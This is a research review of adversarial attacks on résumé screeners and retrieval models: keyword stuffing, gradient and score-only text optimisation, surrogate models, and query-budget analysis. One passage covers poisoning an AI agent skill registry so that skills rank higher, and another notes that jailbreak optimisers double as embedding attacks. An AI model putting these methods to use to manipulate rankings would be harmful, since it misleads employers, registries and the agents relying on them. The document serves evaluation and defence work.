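The newer tests of keyword attacks on embedding models use search engines, where a short query takes the place of the job description. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted either a whole query or just its keywords into passages unrelated to the query, then checked where each passage ranked in a collection of millions.

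One copy of the query was rarely enough to move an unrelated passage into the top five. Three copies at the start of the passage put it there for 34% to 47% of queries, depending on which of five embedding models ranked the passages. Three copies of the keywords alone did so for 13% to 32%. Complete phrases therefore worked better than loose words on newer models, as they did on the encoder in 2021, although a complete query also contains a few more words. Larger models were not reliably harder to manipulate.

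Raising a résumé's rank can be easier than raising a document's rank in search results, because a résumé for a suitable job is already relevant and needs only a small increase. But a job description is much longer than a search query and covers many topics, so a few inserted words match a smaller part of it, which makes the task harder.

Adding even one word to a document can raise its rank. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, attacked two rerankers, which are models that reorder a simpler method's list by reading the query and each document together. They added the word closest in meaning to the query as a whole to a document in a list of 100. Putting the word at the beginning, which requires no access to the model, raised the document's rank in 44% to 57% of cases. The average gain was between four and nine places.

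They also used gradients to pick out 20 promising positions for the word, then tried all 20 and kept the one with the highest score. This raised the success rate to about 90% on the reranker built on the language model BERT. On the other reranker, monoT5, the rate was only 59% to 65%, not much better than putting the word first. The documents were only about 100 words long, so an attacker who could see scores might have done as well by trying every position.

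Documents between about 40th and 80th place were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that those at the top already have nearly the highest possible score, while those at the bottom are too far off topic for one word to help. If the same is true of résumés, a small edit would help an applicant ranked in the middle most, but might still leave them below the cutoff.

These tests cover embedding models and rerankers. Chatbots that score résumés vary more. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), keyword stuffing raised an irrelevant résumé's score by almost 80 points out of 100 with some chatbots and not at all with others.

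### What do gradients add?

An attacker who has the model's weights can search for whatever text produces the highest score, rather than only choosing words from the job description. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) describes such an attack on embedding models. It starts with a passage that the attacker wants people to see and adds 100 arbitrary tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The attack uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would bring the passage closer to the query. It then calculates the exact similarity for the most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this 100 times. As with the attack on résumés, the attacker doesn't need to see the competing documents.

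They compared this with query stuffing, which fills the same space with copies of the query. In both cases the attacker's passage competed with 8.8 million others. The table gives the share of 50 queries for which the attacker's passage ranked first.

| Embedding model | Query stuffing | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models in the main test | 6% to 84% | 100% |
| Stella | 38% | 96% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 16% | 100% |
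| Qwen3-Embedding | 98% | 96% |

How much an attacker gains from having the weights depends on the model. With GTE-ModernBERT, attacks always succeeded with the weights but only occasionally without them. With Qwen3-Embedding, another of the newer models, copying the query worked just as well as using the weights.

Applicants who knew which model an employer used could often get its weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that seven of the ten best retrieval models at the time were open. Crafting one passage took them just under an hour on a single graphics card. Research on getting language models to break their rules is also improving the tools. *TROPT* (2026) compared 14 methods of optimising text, and those that worked best for that purpose were also best at attacking embedding models.

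The gradient attack produces strings of unrelated words that are obviously not a description of work experience. Ben-Tov and Sharif also made a version that favours more fluent text, but its sentences still make little sense. An applicant would have to hide the text or hope that nobody reads the résumé. Keywords from the job description score lower on most models, but they can truthfully describe the applicant, and a recruiter can read them without noticing anything odd.

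### Is the score enough?

The 2021 attack needs only similarity scores, not gradients, weights or rivals' résumés. An attacker who knew nothing about the software but could submit résumés and see their scores should therefore be able to run essentially the same attack. This is an inference from how the procedure works, and Samadi and colleagues didn't test it.

The attacker would need to change the first phase, because an employer's system compares résumés with the job description and won't compare two versions of the job description. They could skip that phase and test every word of the job description on their résumé, which takes more tests but gives the same kind of result. On TF-IDF, this attacker would have one advantage over someone who knows only the formula, because the scores already reflect the pool's exact word weights.

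Other attacks need just as little access to the model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes several ways to raise a text's score, including swapping words, repeating them and inserting new content. Only the word-swapping attack that uses gradients to choose the swaps requires the model's parameters.

The best evidence that scores are enough comes from an online registry of "skills", text files of instructions that AI agents follow to do particular tasks. Such registries commonly rank skills by how similar their embeddings are to that of a user's query, much as hiring software ranks résumés. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) took 100 real skills and added 20 tokens to each, about 1% of the average file.

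Saha and colleagues' score-only attack builds the addition one token at a time. A small language model proposes 50 ways to continue the text, and the attacker gets a similarity score for each and keeps the four best versions for the next round. They used it on an OpenAI embedding model whose weights they didn't have. The altered skill scored higher than the original 86% of the time, and it rose 6.7 places on average when ranked against the top 20 skills in its category. The attack needs nearly 4,000 scores for each file, far more than the keyword attack.

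The altered skills still beat the baseline in 74% of cases when scored with a formula modelled on the registry's own, which adds word matching and download counts to the embedding score. This suggests that a hybrid system can be vulnerable even if the attack targets only the embedding part.

Gradients did help where Saha and colleagues could use them. On two open embedding models, the gradient attack gained 2.4 and 2.7 places, while the attack that used only scores gained 1.5 and 1.0. An applicant can therefore attack with scores alone, but having the model's weights can make the attack on that model stronger.

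Having the weights of a different model helped an attacker less than seeing scores from the model that did the ranking. The text that Saha and colleagues optimised with gradients on the open models gained 2.6 and 2.8 places on OpenAI's, less than half the gain of an attacker who could see only those scores.

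## What can an applicant do who can only test résumés?

An applicant who knows nothing about the software could still learn which words raise a résumé's rank by submitting résumés and watching the results. Samadi and colleagues tried this in the second half of their 2021 study, querying a ranker that returned either an accept/reject decision or a rank.

They ran one experiment for each kind of answer, and both had striking results. But neither experiment tested an attacker who knows nothing and has only what their threat model calls "limited access".

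### How the attack works

The attacker collects many résumés, finds out which words would help each one, and trains a neural network on the results. The network then predicts which words to add to another résumé.

The network receives a résumé as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each vocabulary word that the résumé contains. With a vocabulary of "python", "sql" and "teaching", a résumé that mentions only Python and teaching becomes 1, 0, 1. The network has three hidden layers and outputs, for each candidate word, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that adding the word would help. Each word gets its own estimate, so the network can recommend several words for one résumé and none for another.

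### Getting past an accept/reject rule

The researchers wrote the oracle's rules themselves for the accept/reject experiment. They give one example, a rule that accepts a résumé if it lists Python as a skill.

The researchers paired each of their 100 résumés with each of 50 job descriptions to make 5,000 records. To keep the network small, they used only the 20 most frequent words in the résumés and job descriptions. Each record was a row of 40 ones and zeros, 20 for the résumé and 20 for the job description. Each record's label marked which of the 20 words would get the résumé accepted.

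The researchers trained the network on 2,450 records, monitored its progress on another 1,050, and kept 1,500 for the final test. After they added the suggested words to the test résumés, the acceptance rate rose from 20% to about 100%. Samadi (2020) reported a final rate of over 95% in the earlier master's thesis.

This confirms that a filter checking for a particular word will accept anyone who adds it. But if the rule is as simple as the one in the example, an attacker doesn't need a neural network to find the word. They could add the 20 words to a rejected résumé one at a time and find the right one in at most 20 tests, or add all 20 at once without testing. If the job advertisement asks for Python, an applicant can guess the rule from the advertisement.

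The experiment can't show how well the attack would work when applicants compete for limited places. All 1,500 test résumés could pass because the rule didn't limit how many it accepted, whereas an employer with ten interview slots has to turn the rest away. The attack also depended on the word the rule required being among the 20 candidate words, so the network could not have suggested a rarer skill that wasn't on the list.

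It isn't even clear that the rule was that simple. On the monitoring records, the network had a recall of 0.6, which means that it found 60% of the words that would have helped. If "python" had been the only word that could help, the network would have rescued about 60% of the rejected résumés, and the acceptance rate would have reached about 68%:

$$20\% + 0.6 \times 80\% = 68\%$$

Almost everyone could have been accepted with that recall only if most résumés had several words that would work. So the rules were probably looser than the example, or the reported recall is wrong.

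### Moving up a ranking

The researchers had too few résumés for the ranking experiment, so they cut each of the 100 real ones in half and joined every top half to every bottom half. This makes 10,000 résumés if the originals are counted. The vocabulary grew to 9,054 words.

They then picked one job description at random and prepared the training examples in three steps:

1. They ran the first phase of their white-box attack on the job description to find its 50 most influential words.
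2. They added one of these words to a résumé and asked the ranker whether the résumé's position had improved. The label was 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. They did the same for every word and every résumé, which gave each résumé a row of 50 labels.

They trained the network on 4,900 résumés, monitored it on 2,100 and tested it on 3,000. More than 200 of the test résumés rose by over 400 places after the researchers added the predicted words, and more than 400 rose by between 150 and 200. According to Samadi, over half of the résumés gained more than 150 places. The paper's chart groups all results below a five-place gain in a single bar, so it doesn't show whether any résumés fell.

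### How large is a gain of 400 places?

Samadi and colleagues don't state the size of the pool, and the gains mean little without it. The pool must have been larger than the original 100 résumés, because no résumé can rise 400 places among 100. The most likely sizes are 3,000 (the test set) and 10,000 (the whole collection).

The table converts the gains into shares of the pool and shows what those shares would mean in a pool of 250 résumés. An average opening attracts about that many, according to a Glassdoor estimate that the paper cites.

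| Assumed pool | Gain | Share of the pool | Same share among 250 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 150 places | 5% | 12 or 13 places |
| 3,000 | 400 places | 13% | 33 places |
| 10,000 | 150 places | 1.5% | 4 places |
| 10,000 | 400 places | 4% | 10 places |

The white-box attack on the same encoder moved the average résumé up by 12% of the pool with 10 single words and by 18% with 20. If Samadi's figure is right, a typical résumé in the black-box experiment gained between 150 and 400 places, or at most 13% of the pool. So the black-box attack was probably weaker, even though its gains look more than ten times as large.

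Splicing the résumés probably also inflated the number of places gained. Each spliced résumé shares its top half with 99 others and its bottom half with another 99, so many of them must have had similar scores. A small increase in score would then move a résumé past many near-copies.

The crowding may also have made the oracle more informative than a real one, because adding almost any useful word would have changed the résumé's rank. In a pool of 250 different people, many useful words wouldn't move the résumé past anyone, so the attacker would wrongly record them as useless.

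In their later study of language models, Baxi and colleagues used one job description and a pool of ten, and they warn that the size of the effect may differ for other roles and larger pools.

### What the attacker already knew

The researchers chose the black-box attacker's 50 candidate words with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which the ranker also used. Only someone who knew or guessed the encoder could have made that list, yet a black-box attacker is supposed to know nothing about the ranker.

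The published paper and an earlier draft differ on where the labels came from. In the published version, they come from querying the ranker to see whether each word improved a résumé's position, as described above. In the draft, Samadi and colleagues write that they used the white-box technique to find the 50 words that improve each résumé's ranking, and don't mention queries at this stage. If the draft is accurate, the attacker got the labels from the white-box method as well.

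In the published version, Samadi and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't need to know the encoder, because the attacker could use a different one or pick the most frequent words. This is plausible, but they didn't test either option. They also left for future work the gray-box case, in which the attacker knows that the ranker uses some embedding but not which one. They could have tested that case by choosing the attack's words with a different encoder from the ranker's.

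The word list is probably easy to replace. Mu and colleagues extracted keywords by matching each job description against a list of common professional skills from LinkedIn data, a method that requires no knowledge of the model. An attacker could also start from every word in the job description. Either list might contain more useless words than the encoder's list, in which case the attack would need more tests to do equally well.

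### Half a million tests

The number of queries is a much bigger problem. Testing 50 words on each of 10,000 résumés takes

$$10{,}000 \times 50 = 500{,}000$$

queries, plus another 10,000 to find out where each résumé started. An applicant who submitted one résumé every minute, day and night, would need almost a year. Leaving out the 3,000 test résumés, which a real attacker wouldn't have to label, still leaves 350,000 queries.

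Samadi and colleagues don't limit the number of queries, and they acknowledge that they didn't study how that number affects the attack's performance. They suggest that a smaller training set might be enough. They also recognise that an attacker would have to submit many résumés without arousing suspicion. For the accept/reject experiment, they respond that résumés are easy to find online and that the attacker could spread them over several vacancies at the same company, if it uses the same algorithm or rules for all of them.

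Spreading the tests across vacancies could work for a fixed rule that applies to every vacancy. It doesn't work for the ranking experiment, because the words that help depend on the job description. An applicant who tests résumés on a vacancy for a database administrator learns little about which words would help a web designer. Even if the same words helped everywhere, dividing 500,000 tests among 100 vacancies would give each one 5,000 extra applications, or 20 times the usual number. Unless the system discarded the test résumés, they would also compete with one another, so the pool would no longer be fixed.

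An applicant can use far fewer queries by testing the 50 words on their own résumé. This takes 51 queries, including one for the starting rank, and gives them the labels that the network is trained to predict, without the prediction errors. The network would save each applicant 50 queries, so 10,000 applicants for the same job would have to use it to offset the queries needed for its training labels. For a different job, the attacker would have to start again.

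The network's one advantage is that the attacker can train it on other people's résumés and submit their own only once, so their application is never rejected during testing. But they could get the same protection by testing copies of their résumé under another name.

### The reported scores can't all be right

Samadi and colleagues report three scores for each network. Precision is the share of the recommended words that really help, and recall is the share of the helpful words that the network recommends. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

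$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The F1 scores in the paper don't match the precision and recall beside them.

| Experiment | Recall | Precision | Reported F1 | F1 from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Ranking | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average. The gap between them is

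$$\frac{P + R}{2} - \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{(P - R)^2}{2(P + R)}$$

and since a square can't be negative, neither can the gap. The ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.65 in both experiments, so neither F1 score can be higher than that. In the accept/reject experiment, even perfect precision would give an F1 of only 0.75 with a recall of 0.6.

Rounding is one of a few innocent explanations to rule out. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes a method that treats each published score as a range of possible values and checks whether the experiment could have produced all the scores. Rounding doesn't explain the scores here, because even if the recall of 0.6 was just under 0.65 and the precision of 0.7 was just under 0.75, the average would still be below 0.70.

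The researchers may instead have calculated the scores separately for each word and then averaged them. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that people use two formulas for this. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other takes the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall. The second formula gives at most 0.65 here, and Opitz and Burst proved that the first never gives a higher result than the second.

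The mismatch remains even if the three scores come from different points in the training, as they might, since the paper describes each as a maximum value. The F1 at any point is at most the average of precision and recall at that point, which can't exceed the average of their maximums. The remaining explanations are a typing error, or an F1 score that the researchers calculated on different data or averaged differently from the other two.

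Errors of this kind are common. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 papers on predicting software defects and found demonstrable errors in 22. In 16 of those, the reported scores were inconsistent with one another or with the data. They caution that some of the errors may be trivial, such as a wrongly copied number. The acceptance rates and rank gains in the 2021 study come from a separate test, so the wrong F1 scores don't invalidate them. But a reader can't check those results the same way, and has less reason to trust them.

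### Did the network add anything?

The training and test résumés came from the same 100 people. *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, warns about this with the example of a medical dataset with many samples from each patient. If a patient's samples are in both the training and test data, the results look better than they would for a new patient. The checklist therefore recommends keeping all of a patient's samples in one set or the other.

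Samadi and colleagues don't say how they divided their résumés between the training and test sets. If they divided them at random, nearly every half-résumé in the test set would also have appeared in dozens of training résumés. The network could then have done well by memorising which words help which halves, and might do worse on a new person's résumé. The accept/reject experiment has the same weakness, because each résumé appears in 50 records.

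The mistake is widespread and can change a study's conclusion. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports from 17 fields of test information leaking into training, affecting 329 papers. They found that complex models for predicting civil wars had appeared to beat a much older statistical method only because of such leaks.

The 2021 study also doesn't compare its method with the obvious alternative of adding all 50 words, which needs no network and no queries. Samadi and colleagues dismiss this kind of approach as naive, but in their own white-box tests, adding all 50 word pairs did almost as well as adding the best 20, so choosing carefully may not matter much.

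The precision of 0.68 is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't say how many of the 50 words helped a typical résumé. If half did, recommending all 50 would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The resulting F1 of 0.67 is slightly better than the 0.65 implied by the network's own precision and recall.

In the draft, Samadi and colleagues write that they added "the 50 predicted words" to each résumé. Taken literally, this means they added every candidate word, so the network's predictions would have made no difference to the rank gains. In the published version, they write that they added the words the network identified, which is more likely.

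Simple methods have outperformed more elaborate systems before. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three common pitfalls in each. When they re-examined a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, a simple linear model did better on the same data.

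### What survives

The ranking experiment is still evidence that adding words from a job description raises the ranking of most résumés on this encoder, even when an imperfect method selects the words. The white-box experiment had already shown this, with a known pool size. The accept/reject experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that applicants can defeat a crude keyword filter.

An applicant with no knowledge of the algorithm and few tests can probably climb a ranking, because 51 tests on one résumé would be enough to find which of the candidate words improve its rank. But neither experiment shows this, and the study doesn't measure how far such an applicant would rise. Booth publicised a rise of 16 places as what job applicants can achieve, but that figure comes from the white-box attack, and the article doesn't mention that the attacker has to know the algorithm.

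### An experiment that fits the threat model

A fairer test could use the same encoder and the same kind of network, with these changes:

- **The attacker chooses candidate words from the advertisement or a public list of skills.** They don't use the ranker's encoder, and they leave out words that would be untrue of the applicant.
- **The researchers separate people before they splice anything.** Splicing the résumés of 70 people makes 4,900 training examples, and the other 30 people supply the test résumés. The pool consists of about 250 further people's real résumés.
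- **Every query counts towards a budget, including those that label the training data.** The researchers repeat the attack with, say, 10, 50, 500 and 5,000 queries.
- **The accept/reject oracle applies a cutoff to the ranking.** It might accept only the top ten, so that a résumé can pass only by displacing another.
- **The attack runs on many job descriptions.** The 2021 ranking experiment used one.

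The network should then be compared with simpler attacks that have the same information and the same budget. Such a comparison can reverse a result. When Suya and colleagues reviewed attacks on image classifiers, one newer paper's claim to outperform an older method no longer held once they gave the older method comparable resources. For résumés, the simpler attacks would be adding every candidate word, adding a random selection, and testing words directly on the applicant's own résumé. A comparison with the white-box attack would show how much room for improvement remains.

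An applicant with 50 candidate words and a budget of 51 queries can find the effect of every word on their résumé by testing each one directly. The network could therefore be useful mainly to applicants who can make fewer queries, and only if it had learned something from other people's résumés that also applies to theirs.

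## How many queries does an attack need?

The smallest search in the previous section took 51 queries, one for the applicant's starting rank and one for each of 50 candidate keywords. It tested each keyword separately. If an applicant has room for only ten keywords and wants the ten that together most improve the résumé's rank, the number of queries depends on how thoroughly they search.

| Method | Queries | Weakness |
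|---|---|---|
| Test each word once and add the ten best | 51 | Ignores words whose effects overlap |
| Add the best word, retest the rest, and repeat until there are ten | 455 | Can miss words that help only in combination |
| Test every possible set of ten | 10,272,278,170 | Takes far too long |

The middle method, greedy selection, takes 50 tests to choose the first word, 49 to choose the second, and so on down to 41 for the tenth, for a total of 455. At one query a minute, the first method takes under an hour, greedy selection takes seven and a half hours, and testing every set takes nearly 20,000 years.

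### How much can one answer reveal?

Information theory sets a minimum number of queries for any method. Each accept/reject answer carries at most one bit, enough to halve the possibilities, so 33 answers can distinguish at most 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possibilities. An attacker therefore needs at least 34 answers to single out one of the 10.3 billion sets.

A rank in a pool of 100 has 100 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Five ranks can distinguish at most 100⁵ (10 billion) sets, slightly fewer than the total, so an attacker needs at least six ranks.

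Real attacks need far more queries, because these minimums assume that every answer is as informative as possible. An applicant can only ask how the software ranks a particular résumé, and can often predict most of the answer. Someone in 40th place who adds one word will probably stay within a few places of 40th, so the new rank provides much less than 6.6 bits of information.

Accept/reject answers are even easier to predict. If only one test in 100 leads to acceptance, the average answer carries

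$$-0.01 \log_2 0.01 - 0.99 \log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

and the minimum rises from 34 answers to about 410.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an applicant only needs a set that gets them an interview, not the single best one. If one set in 100 is good enough, picking sets at random takes 100 tries on average.

### What if the only answer is yes or no?

Suppose the applicant is in 40th place, the employer accepts the top ten, and no single keyword moves them up more than three places. All 50 single-word tests then end in rejection. Greedy selection fails at the first step because the results don't show which keyword helps most.

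Ilyas and colleagues faced this problem with image classifiers that show only the top few labels, which at first don't include the one the attacker wants. Their solution starts with a picture that the classifier already gives the desired label, then gradually blends in the original picture, backing off whenever that label disappears.

An applicant could adapt this method by adding all 50 keywords at once. If the software accepts the résumé, they can remove the keywords one at a time and put back any whose removal leads to a rejection. This takes at most 51 queries. If they have a rough idea of which keywords matter most, they could instead try the top 25, then more or fewer depending on the result, and find how many they need in about six further tests. Both methods assume that adding a keyword never hurts, and neither helps if the résumé fails even with all 50.

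### How can an attacker estimate a gradient from scores?

Testing inputs one by one is practical for 50 keywords but not for a picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. One early attack raised and lowered each number slightly to estimate the gradient, which is how the classifier's score changes with each number. This takes two queries per number, or 301,056 for one complete gradient. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) reports that this attack needed over two million queries on average for each picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

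Ilyas and colleagues changed all the numbers at once:

1. The attacker generates random noise, adds a little of it to the picture, and asks the classifier for the probability of the label they want.
2. They subtract the same noise from the original picture and ask again.
3. They multiply the noise by the difference between the two probabilities. If adding the noise helped, it counts in favour of that direction. If it hurt, it counts against.
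4. They repeat this with new noise and average the results.

In symbols, the estimate from *n* samples of noise is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \left[ P(y \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x - \sigma u_i) \right]$$

where *x* is the picture, *y* is the label the attacker wants, $u_i$ is the noise and $\sigma$ controls how much of it the attacker adds. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that the estimate recommends, without straying too far from the original picture, and starts again. A fixed budget forces a compromise, since spending more queries on each estimate leaves fewer steps.

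This attack used 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated gradients. It still needed thousands of queries per picture, and millions when the classifier returned only a label.

Their method of testing noisy copies when scores are hidden also works for rankings. If a system returns an ordered list of labels, the attack averages the position of the attacker's target label over the copies. This average can replace the missing score because it changes more smoothly than a single position, which moves in jumps.

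Applicants choosing among 50 keywords hardly need any of this, because they can test each one directly.

### An attack that sees only the order

The most detailed measurements of an attack using ranks alone come from image search. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues altered the picture a shopper submits so that a chosen group of products would appear in a chosen order. They tried to maximise the score described earlier, which depends only on how many pairs of products are in the right order.

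The researchers allowed 1,000 queries per attack. They tested the attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on Stanford Online Products, a set of more varied product photographs. They ran 10,000 attacks in each experiment, with random target orders, so about half the pairs of pictures were already in the target order by chance before any attack.

For comparison, they built a white-box version that uses the model's exact gradients. It penalises each pair in the wrong order by how far the two similarities would have to shift to correct the order, and reduces the total penalty over 24 steps. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order for groups of five products, when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels.

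| Attack | Clothing | Varied products |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, concerned only with the order | 78% | 97% |
| White-box, also keeping the products near the top | 71% | 72% |
| Black-box, estimating gradients from the order | 71% | 64% |
| Black-box, random changes | 65% | 61% |

Both black-box attacks in the table had access to the complete ranking, so they didn't need to keep the products near the top. The attack in the first row didn't need to either, which makes it the fair comparison. Full knowledge therefore gave an advantage of 7 percentage points on clothing and 33 on varied products.

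The 97% is less useful than it looks because the white-box attack got the order right by letting the products fall from the top five to around 975th place on average, where no shopper would see them. With the same 1,000 queries, estimating gradients beat random changes by only 6 points on clothing and 3 on varied products.

Some attacks would not have reached 100% even with more queries, because some orders are impossible. If three products' embeddings lie on a straight line, no picture can rank the middle one below both of the others.

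### What happens when the attacker sees only the top of the list?

Real services limit how many results they return, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiments with shorter lists. The figures below are for varied products and SPSA, a closely related method of estimating gradients.

| Products to reorder | Whole list visible | Top 50 visible | Only as many places visible as products |
|---|---|---|---|
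| 5 | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| 25 | 61% | 57% | 51% |

An attacker interested in five products did as well seeing 50 places as seeing the whole ranking. With 25 products and 25 visible places, the attack achieved almost nothing, because any product that dropped out of view counted as a failure and returned no further information. Larger changes to the picture gave the attacker more freedom but made this problem worse by pushing more products off the visible list.

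The researchers then attacked JD SnapShop, the image search of the Chinese retailer JD.com, which returned the top 50 products and allowed each user 500 queries a day. In one demonstration, the attack put the top five products in the intended order after 200 queries, which took under three minutes. To collect more results, the researchers reduced each attack to 100 queries, so one account could make five attacks a day.

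With 100 queries, the attack put 59% of pairs in the right order for groups of ten products and 52% for groups of 25. Results were similar on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search: 73% for groups of five, 58% for ten and 50%, no better than chance, for 25. The attack could therefore influence the order of a few products but not of a long list.

JD's service returned a similarity score for each product, but the researchers ignored the scores to make the test harder. An attacker who used them might have needed fewer queries. The attack could not work on some searches because many products had exactly the same score. In a search for a machine-learning textbook, for instance, every result from 22nd to 50th place was tied.

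These results are for image search, and the numbers don't carry over to hiring. The attacker in image search changes the query, which corresponds to the job description in hiring, and applicants can't change that. Applicants also have an easier goal, since they want to raise only one document and don't care how the others are ordered. But the effect of a short list should carry over.

### Can an attacker practise on a copy?

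Attackers can avoid most live queries by building or borrowing a surrogate model, which stands in for the real ranker. They can query the surrogate as often as they like, calculate its gradients, and submit only the finished text to the real ranker. Sending fewer queries also makes them harder to notice. In *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) trained their attack on a surrogate partly because frequent queries might arouse suspicion.

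The method relies on transfer, the tendency of text that fools one model to fool another. Transfer is never complete, so attackers try to make the stand-in resemble the target. Three attacks on web search show how many queries to the target this takes. In each, the attacker wants a page to rank higher for a particular search query, which corresponds to the job description in hiring.

*PRADA* describes an attack that uses both a surrogate and live queries. The attacker sends the search engine many queries and trains the surrogate to score each query's top result above the other 99. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to find the words on their own page that matter most to its rank. They replace these words with synonyms one at a time, check the page's rank on the real search engine after each replacement, and keep only the replacements that improve the rank. This takes up to 50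 live checks for a full web page and up to 20 for a short passage, in addition to the queries used to train the surrogate.

The attack raised 96.7% of web pages and 91.4% of passages, though a rise of a single place counted as a success. The live checks were probably important, since only 39.6% of pages and 47.8% of passages rose without them and without the rule that replacements must be synonyms.

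In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) relied entirely on a copy of the target, without live checks. They collected the target's result lists for 6,980 queries and took 29 results from each, mostly from the top. Each set of 29 gives 406 pairs of passages, with the target's ranking showing which passage in each pair it placed higher. The researchers trained the copy first on a public set of questions and answers, then on about 2.7 million of these ranked pairs. The copy and the target then shared 77% of their top ten results.

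The attack uses the copy's gradients to write six words that raise a passage's rank, while other models check that the words read naturally and fit the passage. Adding the words to passages near the bottom of a list of 1,000 raised 92% of them on one target ranker and 94% on the other, but only 15% and 22% reached the top 100. The attack still worked, but less well, when Liu and colleagues wrote the words using a copy of one ranker and tried them on the other, with 6% and 19% of passages reaching the top 100.

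### Does the attacker need to train the copy?

The attacker can also use a model that someone else has trained for a similar purpose as a stand-in for the target. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared this with training a stand-in on the target's own results. The attack takes each sentence from the attacker's page, shifts its embedding towards the query or the top-ranked page, and turns the new embedding back into words. It then tries each new sentence at every position on the page. It uses the stand-in only to help choose the best version, by scoring how relevant each one is to the query.

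The table shows how often the attack put a passage into the top ten with each stand-in. The last row is for a simple alternative, pasting the search query at the start of the passage.

| Stand-in | Queries to train it | Top ten, starting from 51st to 100th | Top ten, starting from 996th to 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target's results | 6,837 | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| Trained on the target's results | 200 | 83.1% | 47.5% |
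| Four borrowed models | None | 74.3% to 85.2% | 35.1% to 47.6% |
| No stand-in, query pasted | None | 86.9% | 47.8% |

Thousands of training queries clearly helped, but 200 were no better than choosing a good borrowed model. An attacker may not know which one to choose, though. Of the four borrowed models, the one that did best at ordinary search worked worst for the attack.

Attacks that use the surrogate to write the text lose more effectiveness when it is a poor match for the ranker being attacked. Bigdeli and colleagues tested the six-word method from *Order-Disorder* with a limit of twelve words. It moved 30.6% of the passages ranked 51st to 100th into the top ten with their best surrogate, but only 2.7% with a borrowed model. The synonym method from *PRADA* moved 3.5% and 1.9% into the top ten, respectively. With the best surrogate, it raised 77.9% of the passages, but most of them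 did not rise far enough to reach the top ten.

All three attacks depend on information that an applicant usually can't get. Anyone can type thousands of queries into a search engine and read the results, but an applicant usually can't submit thousands of job descriptions to hiring software and see how it ranks a pool of résumés for each. Even the attack that uses a borrowed model can use the top-ranked page as a guide, whereas applicants don't normally see the top-ranked résumé. They can still borrow a public embedding model, use the job description as their guide and hope that the result also works on the employer's software.

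### What do the extra queries buy?

An attacker can paste the search query into a document without querying the ranker, and this simple attack beat most of the elaborate ones. On the two rankers that Liu and colleagues attacked, it moved about 90% of the bottom passages into the top 100, compared with 15% and 22% for their own method. In *PRADA*'s tests, overwriting part of a document with the query's words raised the rank of 93.1% of web pages and 99.5% of passages. On passages, it did better than the attack with live checks.

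The elaborate attacks are mainly harder to notice. *PRADA* asked people whether someone had tampered with a page. They judged 85% of the pages altered with synonyms to be genuine, close to the 88% for unaltered pages, but only 6% of the pages with repeated query words.

An applicant can probably disguise an attack more easily than a web attacker can. A search query at the start of an unrelated web page looks odd, but recruiters expect a résumé to list skills, including some that match the advertisement. So an applicant can get much of the simple method's effect without the queries that web attackers use to hide it. That advantage disappears if the list becomes implausibly long or includes skills that the rest of the résumé contradicts.

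### Can a few live queries improve on a copy?

An attacker can also combine a stand-in with live queries. To attack image classifiers, Suya and colleagues first prepared a picture on local models. If it failed to fool the target, they started the live-query attack from that picture instead of the original. On two sets of small pictures, this cut the average number of queries by over 75%. On ImageNet, pictures prepared on local models alone fooled the target only 3.4% of the time, while the combined attack succeeded almost every time.

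An applicant could do the same with a résumé by ranking the 50 keywords on a public embedding model, then testing only the ten most promising on the real system. That takes 11 queries instead of 51. It would work well if mostly the same words helped on both models, and the applicant would find out fairly quickly if they didn't.

Suya and colleagues also saved queries by choosing their targets. When an attacker wanted to alter any ten pictures out of 100, starting with the most promising took over 70% fewer queries than taking them in random order. Someone applying for many similar jobs could likewise concentrate on the vacancies where their résumé already scores well on a stand-in model.

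### Are newer attacks cheaper?

The 2025 and 2026 attacks described earlier need anywhere from zero to thousands of queries. Tamber and Lin's attacks, which use copied queries and keywords, need none, and neither does the simplest version of the one-word attack by Karmakar and colleagues. The score-only attack by Saha and colleagues needs the most, at nearly 4,000 for a single file.

The number of queries depends mainly on how many choices the attacker leaves open, not on the year of the attack. Trying one known word at every position in a 100-word document takes about 100 queries, and choosing ten words from a list of 50 takes 455 with greedy selection. Writing 20 tokens freely takes thousands. An applicant with a job description already has a short list of good words to try, so they can use the attacks that need fewer queries.

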